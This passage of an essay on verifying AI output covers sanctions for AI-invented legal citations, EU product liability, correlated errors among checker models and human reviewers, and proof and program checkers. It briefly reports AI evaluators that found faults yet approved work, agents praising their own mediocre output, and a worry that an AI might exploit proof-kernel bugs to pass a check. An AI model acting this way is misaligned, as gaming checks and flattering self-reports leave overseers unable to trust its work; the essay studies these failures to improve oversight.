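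Some later penalties are much larger. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of false AI citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, so the court was in effect paying for inspection. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

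Responsibility is harder to assign when several people handle a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a Delaware brief. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, sparing the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The leniency is understandable, but a checker who gets the work too late to check it can do little to stop defects.

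Sending a defective brief back does not always fix it. Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, filed a correction containing more fake cases after a court caught them citing fake cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer in another Delaware dispute who had used an AI tool to revise a brief without verifying its citations. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a new version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In Toyota's terms, these lawyers reworked the part without changing the process that produced it.

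### The number of cases

Charlotin's database mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it misses invented material that nobody noticed. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In the United Kingdom, Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

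The total keeps growing, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert interviewed him. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and calls invented citations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, the AI's makers did more than the fines to bring about the improvement.

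The fines also do not reach many of the people involved. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes most of the decisions in the database concern people representing themselves. They have no professional licence to lose, and many turned to AI because they could not get a lawyer.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A court sanction falls on the person who used the model, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer pay for certain kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian parliament had yet to receive a government bill to implement the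 directive.

*Liability for defective products* (2024), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, classes software, including AI systems, as a product even if customers only use it over the internet. Liability does not depend on fault, so an injured person need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Free software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt.

A product is legally defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Being unfit for use is not enough. A model that adds up an invoice wrongly has produced a defect that should not be passed on, but that error alone does not make the model a defective product.

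When judging whether a product is safe, a court must consider how people can be expected to use it, including some careless uses, how it may interact with other products, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough by itself.

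Parts of the directive resemble Toyota's practice of returning a defect to its source. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a company builds a defective model into its own product, an injured person can claim from both the company and the model's developer. But the developer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the company's instructions, as it did with Toyota's mismatched tapped hole.

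An outsider could find it very hard to prove a defect in an AI system, and the directive makes some allowance for this. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining the model's inner workings. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Showing that its own checks missed the defect would not be enough, since a better check might have found it.

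The directive's main limitation is the kind of damage it covers. It applies to death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not to property used only for work or data used even partly for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim, not companies. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. A client whose case fails because of an invented citation would have to rely on other law, as would a firm that pays the wrong supplier because a model misread an invoice.

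The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about bringing them back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The centre-right argued that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

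### Penalties as prices

A penalty comes too late to stop a defect from being passed on. By the time a judge fines a lawyer for a false citation, the citation has reached the court and the other side has spent time looking for a case that does not exist. A penalty can give people a reason to check next time, and the strength of that reason depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

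Suppose that checking every citation in a brief costs $300 of a lawyer's time. If one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case, and the other side notices half of them, skipping the check leads to a penalty once in 100 briefs. A $5,000 fine adds an average of $50 to the cost of each unchecked brief, so a lawyer who thinks only of money will skip the check. A $39,000 penalty adds $390, which makes checking worthwhile. But if a better model invents a case in only one brief in 500, even the larger penalty adds $39. As models improve, fixed fines give lawyers less reason to check, much as inspectors miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

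A lawyer can pay a fine and carry on as before, but disciplinary proceedings can end a career, and dismissal of the case punishes the client too. The effect of these threats is difficult to measure because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers would cite without them. Science offers a rough comparison, since researchers rarely face a judge over a false reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yian Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. But courts have opposing lawyers with a strong interest in finding false citations, so any difference between courts and science may be due as much to inspection as to fines.

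Courts have also begun to ask for checks before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This still relies on the maker's word, as Boeing did when a mechanic marked a measurement as complete. The court could instead look up each citation on arrival and refuse any filing that cites a case it cannot find. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project that already compare citations with real court records. Such a check would have stopped the six cases in *Mata*, but not the Delaware brief that described real decisions falsely.

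## Checking by a second model or a person

If an engineer cannot trust a model to approve its own work, another model or a person could check it. The argument against enforcing the rule on AI includes the premise that these other checkers miss the same defects or cannot keep up with the volume, which would exclude this option. Whether they miss the same defects is a question of independence, which has an exact definition.

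### The arithmetic of a second check

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Two checks therefore miss defects independently if the second is no more likely to miss a defect that got past the first than to miss any other defect. If *m* is the share of defects that the first check misses, and *c* is the share of those missed defects that the second check misses too, then

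share missed by both = *m* × *c*.

A second check helps only by catching what the first one misses, so *c* matters more than how good the second check is overall.

Suppose that two checks each miss 15% of defects, as Sandia's inspectors did. If their misses are independent, the second check also misses 15% of what the first missed (*c* = 15%), and together they miss 2.25% of all defects. If *c* is 60%, together they miss 9%. The second check is still worth having in that case, because it reduces missed defects from 15% to 9%, but an engineer who assumed independence would see four times as many defects escape as expected.

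Two inspections of the same part are seldom independent, because a crack too faint for one inspector is probably faint for the next. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes the usual reasoning that if one inspection finds 90% of flaws, two will find 99%. That calculation is valid only if the inspections are independent.

An independent second check helps little unless it is also accurate. A checker that tossed a coin would be independent and would catch half of the defects that the first check missed, but it would also reject half of the good work. Even competent checkers add false alarms. Sandia's inspectors rejected 35% of good parts. If every part had to pass two of them and their errors were independent, about 58% of good parts would be rejected.

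### Inspectors who rely on each other

*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a study in an industrial engineering journal, compared ways of combining two inspectors. Two inspectors did better than one, as expected, but the method of combining them changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%.

Real inspectors may also rely on each other to catch defects, as did the Boeing mechanic who left a measurement to the final door check. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 15% of defects, but each member of a pair takes less care and misses 40%. Even if their misses are independent, 16% of defects get past both, slightly more than get past the inspector working alone.

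Something similar can happen to language models that see each other's verdicts. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) recalls a small pilot in which models acted as worker, verifier and director. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. An engineer can prevent this by hiding the first verdict from the second checker. It is harder to hide from people that a second checker exists.

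### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence involved computer programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With only two programs, the system can stop when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Such systems depend on their programs rarely making the same mistake.

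For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

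The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the researchers calculated that independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on only about 126. Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

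Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original claim was fairly modest. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and cause mistakes by whoever attempts them. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They argued that engineers who assume versions fail independently will expect too much of using multiple versions, not that the method is useless.

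Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. More than half of these never failed in the million further cases. Still, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs, including some written by different agents in different languages, used the circle through three points where the specification needed the smallest circle containing them.

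Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, which two sound programs can outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

### Shared errors among language models

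*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

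These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a second model would miss what the first missed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closer to measuring that. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

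For two checks with the same miss rate *m* and an error correlation *ρ*,

*c* = *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*).

If every wrong choice counts as a miss, an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 give a *c* of about 60%. The less favourable case in the example above is therefore close to the result for three strong models from rival companies.

Using models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were in this experiment. Strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, and three of Google's models had 0.40. Pairing a strong model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were only 66% accurate. The majority vote of six strong models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, where the strong models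 lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best.

Larger panels do not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average error correlation *φ* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

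The correlation among the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of these shared errors may reflect a vague standard rather than poor judgement.

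The evidence is mixed on whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. Among 21 judges of product data in *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same kind of difference on average, but the two ranges overlapped substantially when the models were of similar size. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice of checker. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of a model attempted the same missions, and both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

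### A new conversation or a new model

Models are more lenient towards their own work in the conversation that produced it, and in the earlier comparison of 37 open models, judges from another family helped most. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested both a new conversation and a different model family on the same work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small programs, such as a room-booking service, along with tests for them. A verifier that could not see the builder's conversation then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers compared the tests on versions of the programs with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests and those written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each caught 85.1% of the faults on average, while those written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a new conversation caught 95.4%.

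The builder had understood the task and all of its programs were correct, but it had not tested some of their behaviour, so a later change could have broken that behaviour without anyone noticing. The poor result for GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about other companies' models in general. GPT-5.5 was the only such model in the comparison, it may have been weaker at this task, and it used little more than half as many tokens as the Claude verifier.

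At first, the new tests blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs, mainly because the researchers' software could not execute some of the tests and counted them as failures. The builder exposed this by rejecting the complaints and explaining what was wrong with the testing software. Once the tests ran properly, they still blocked correct programs in eight runs. A builder with no right to dispute the verdicts would have had to change programs that were already correct.

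Song tested adding a second reviewer rather than replacing the first. The material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by the same model in a new conversation found 56 errors. A second such review raised the total to 64, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. The second Claude review missed 91% of the errors the first had missed, and GPT-5.4 missed 69% of them.

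Some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than from the difference between the models, since GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the pair. The results also varied a great deal, with Claude finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which reports an earlier experiment with the same material, found that a second review by the same model helped only in a new conversation.

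Pooling many different reviewers can catch far more errors than relying on one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are harder to notice than a wrong number on the page because the reviewer has to know what should be there. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would normally increase with every system added.

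### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described a system for building whole applications in which a planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the program, and a separate evaluator tested it. The engineer behind it was Prithvi Rajasekaran, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*. All three agents used Claude, so the evaluator and generator had different instructions and tools but belonged to the same model family.

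Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. Separation alone did not fix this, because early evaluators found real problems, reasoned that they did not matter, and approved the work. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions.

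Before each stage of coding, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. The agreement for one stage of a video-game maker had 27 criteria. Once the code was written, the evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and checked the database behind it. If the work fell below a fixed threshold on any measure, such as functionality or visual design, the evaluator sent it back to the generator with a list of faults.

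A single agent also tried to build the same game maker. In its version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, whereas Rajasekaran could play the game that the full system made. The full system cost over 20 times as much, and its evaluator still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. This was one pair of runs, and the full system also had a planner, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

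Anthropic then released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Rajasekaran dropped the coding stages and had the evaluator test the application only after the generator finished building it. The evaluator was still useful on harder tasks, but it had become an unnecessary expense on those the new model could do reliably alone. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. It was less help with the music itself, because Claude cannot hear.

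### How well people catch AI errors

A person may not be a more independent check on a language model than a second model, because reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they form their own and then tend to lean on it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They often noticed an error without revising their own ratings, which they changed in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those without. A gate with these reviewers would have a false accept rate of 56%, worse than that of the agents that tested their own work in a terminal, although rating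 a lesson is more subjective than running a script.

Trust in a machine can make people much worse at catching its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an older experiment, led by Dratsch, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had arranged the cases to build trust, so the drop may be smaller in an ordinary hospital.

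People did much better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where they made their own identification before seeing any advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the United States Military Academy in 3.9%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the mammograms, but committing to an answer first probably protects a reviewer, much as hiding the first inspector's verdict from the second does.

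In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing an AI system's suggested annotations revised fewer of them when they had to make the extra effort of supplying the correction themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 2,784 participants, in which those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations from the system do not consistently help. Outputs that are hard to verify are often the ones that most need human review.

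Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported comparing AI answers with other online sources. A survey like this can measure whether people intend to check, but not how many errors they catch.

### Whether people can keep up

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output needs 50 hours to review 1,000, and an AI pipeline may produce that many in a morning. Sion and April argue that people cannot read agents' code line by line as fast as agents write it. They propose that a person approve a list of what the program must be shown to do, and later read a report on the evidence. The list grows with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code. They have not yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

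Reviewing everything may also take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment in which a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Under those assumptions, a full check saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contain an error. Once a model's error rate falls below that, a sensible manager stops checking every draft, although each remaining error does as much harm as before and Toyota's rule makes no exception for rare defects.

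### Which differences matter most

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that access to information helps a reviewer catch errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts against company accounts, and the researchers limited how many lines of the accounts it could look up. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. Changing the conversation or the model had a much smaller effect in the other studies. A reviewer that cannot see the accounts can judge only whether a figure looks plausible, and the figure presumably passed that test when the draft was written.

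Checking in a new conversation comes next. It raised the share of faults caught from 85% to 95% in Sion and April's test, and it needs no second supplier. Using a model from another family comes third. A good one can find errors that the first model would never find, but the benefit is uneven, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it may be small among the strongest models. Human reviewers can do the equivalent of starting a new conversation by forming an opinion before seeing the machine's.

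The premise about other judges is therefore too strong. Other models miss many of the same defects, but a checker that misses 60% of what got past the first still catches the other 40%. The volume of output is too great for people who try to read everything, but not for models, which can review as fast as they write.

Nearly all of these changes leave errors in a shared specification undetected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists what a maker and a checker may have in common, including their training, their tools and the specification they work from. If the specification is wrong, as the design of Toyota's tapped hole was, a checker that compares the work with it will approve the mistake, whether the checker is a copy of the maker, a rival company's model or a person.

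## Checks that need no judgement: gauges, tests and proofs

A second model or a human reviewer judges the work, and that judgement can be wrong for the same reasons as the maker's. A driller's gauge requires no judgement. If the pin fits, the hole is wide enough, no matter who drilled it or how confident he feels. The remaining premise in the argument against enforcing the rule on AI is that such mechanical checks cover too little of what AI systems produce.

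### Program checkers

Ordinary programs also give wrong answers, so computer scientists were working on this problem long before language models. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan developed the idea of a program checker, which decides whether another program has answered one particular question correctly. A summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, places program checking between the older methods of proving a program right on every input, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

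Suppose a program *P* has answered a question *x*. The checker may run *P* as often as it likes, on *x* or on other questions, and a number *k* sets how sure it has to be. It must meet two conditions:

- If *P* answers every question correctly, the checker accepts with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
- If *P*'s answer to *x* is wrong, the checker rejects with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

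With *k* = 20, a wrong answer gets through less than once in a million times. If *P* is right about *x* but wrong about something else, the checker may accept or reject. A checker could meet both conditions by solving the problem again with a program known to be correct, but then nobody would need *P*, so a useful checker has to take less computation than solving the problem.

For example, *P* might test whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. If *P* reports that they are the same and supplies the matching names, anyone can compare the networks line by line. If it reports that they are different, it has no similar evidence to supply, so the checker picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its names and runs *P* to test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really are different, a correct program always gets this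 right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so *P* has only an even chance of giving an answer consistent with its original claim. After twenty rounds, the chance that *P* has passed them all despite being wrong is about one in a million.

The checker uses *P*'s answers as evidence without assuming that any of them is correct. Asking a language model whether it is sure of its answer is a much weaker check, because the model can output "yes" even when the answer is wrong.

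### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one of the simplest checks of this kind in the 1970s. It tests a claim that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker tosses a coin *n* times to make a list *r* of 0s and 1s. It computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always agree.

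Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the maker's answer, *C*, has 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the check misses it. Two of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s for *r* expose the error.

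Any wrong product fails the check at least half of the time. Suppose one number in column *j* of *C* is wrong, and every coin toss except the *j*th is fixed. Changing the *j*th toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that number's row by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one value exposes the mistake.

For *n* = 1,000, the schoolbook method of multiplying *A* and *B* takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about 3 million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million, and a wrong product passes all of them at most about once in a million times.

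This check has a false reject rate of zero. Freivalds' limit on false accepts holds for every wrong product, including one that somebody designed to deceive the checker, as long as they could not predict the coin tosses. By contrast, the rates that researchers measured for AI models checking their own work were averages over a set of tasks, and harder tasks or a different model could change them.

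A round of Freivalds' test checks a matrix product in about *n*² steps. Some methods of multiplying matrices are faster than the schoolbook one, and many researchers expected someone to find one that also took only about *n*² steps. Checking would then have had little lasting advantage over doing the work again. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that multiplication needs about *n*^2.25 steps. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked part of the proof. If OpenAI's lower bound holds, the test takes fewer steps than any possible method of multiplying, for large enough matrices. The advantage would grow slowly, since *n* has to increase 10,000-fold to make it ten times larger. These exponents leave out constant factors, so they do not give the actual number of steps for a matrix of any particular size.

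### Proof checkers

Few of the things people ask AI models for are matrix products, but many more can come with a proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps.

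In Lean, the author writes the theorem in a precise language and then writes the proof. Each step must apply a rule of logic or a result that has already been proved. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails. The kernel checks only the proof, so it makes no difference whether the author is a professor or a language model, or whether they found the proof by guesswork. Authors can also use a shared library, which according to Hales holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

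People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was very slow. Hales, who led the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, estimates that formalising it took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

AI systems also find new theorems and have Lean check them. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". Lean confirmed the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a model that solved a set of open problems for roughly $2,000 of computing and then wrote a Lean proof of each result. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann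 hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Nobody has to trust the model in any of these cases. No person could read 13 million lines to check its work, but a kernel can check them, so the objection that human checkers cannot keep up with AI does not apply. People do have to trust the kernel, though, and it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

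Lean's developers responded by making it easy to check a proof with several kernels. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still introduce errors, so Breitner had AI translate it into a second programming language with a different compiler. This is a more careful use of duplication than asking several teams to write the same program and hoping they make different mistakes. The check is partly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a false theorem would still have to get past both kernels.

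In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems but would not say he knows them until he has studied them. This is a fair point about knowledge, but a gate only has to stop defects, and a driller can rely on a tested gauge without understanding why it is accurate.

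### Models that prove their own answers

A model can also learn to attach a proof to each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. After answering a question, the model must prove its answer correct to a verifier, a short program that people wrote for that kind of question. The verifier may send the model several rounds of queries before it accepts or rejects the answer.

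The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that every right answer has a proof the verifier always accepts. Soundness means that no model can get a wrong answer accepted with a probability above a small number *s*, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the verifier works. If the verifier accepts a model's answers on a share *β* of questions, then at least a share *β* − *s* of the model's answers are right.

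Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it still holds if somebody retrains the model or replaces it with a dishonest one. The verifier also checks the particular answer the user receives, whereas a model's average test score doesn't show whether that answer is right.

The researchers tried this with greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. To prove it, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

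- 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.
- 53 divides both 212 and 159.

The second check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The first shows that none is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference. A wrong answer always fails at least one check, so *s* is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained small models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They trained one model on only questions and answers, and others on valid proofs as well. One of the models trained on proofs was then trained further with feedback from the verifier. The training data for the most successful model also included the intermediate steps for calculating each proof. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and shows the false reject rate of a gate that requires a proof.

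| Training | Right answers | Answers proved | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| With proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| With proofs and verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| With proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The gate never passes a wrong answer from any of these models, but at first it would have rejected two of every five right ones. Better training prevented most of these rejections. The models given intermediate steps also proved answers that took more steps than any of their examples, so they were not just copying the procedure.

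The task is very easy, since a short ordinary program can calculate both the divisor and its proof without mistakes. Each new kind of question also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. Somebody has to define the right answer before writing the verifier, so these methods can't check a legal memo.

According to Amit and colleagues, developers now widely use a form of training on a verifier's feedback called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This training can make a model right more often, but the guarantee comes from running the verifier on each answer, so a company that sells the model without the verifier can't offer that guarantee.

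Other researchers have changed the verifier so that it can handle more kinds of question, but their checks depend on judgement again. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses a trained model as the verifier, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model acting as verifier may reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones when it is near the limit of its competence.

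### Tests and verified code

The most common mechanical check on AI output is a software test, which covers only the inputs someone chose to try. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 make 1,640 attempts at short programming tasks. Of the resulting programs, 1,519 passed the original tests, but only 1,270 passed a stricter set for the same tasks. The original tests therefore missed faults in at least 249 programs, about one in six of those that passed them.

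Formal verification covers every input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for it, programmers state what a piece of code requires and what it ensures. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The program requires that *n* is not negative, and ensures that the result is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Dafny then tries to prove that the code gives this result for every permitted *n*. Dafny usually needs hints, such as the fact that after *i* steps the running total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2.

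Models have become good at supplying these hints. DafnyBench tests this on 782 programs with the hints removed. The best result was about 68% in the original study and about 89% with newer models, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by returning Dafny's error messages to the model and letting it try again up to 20 times.

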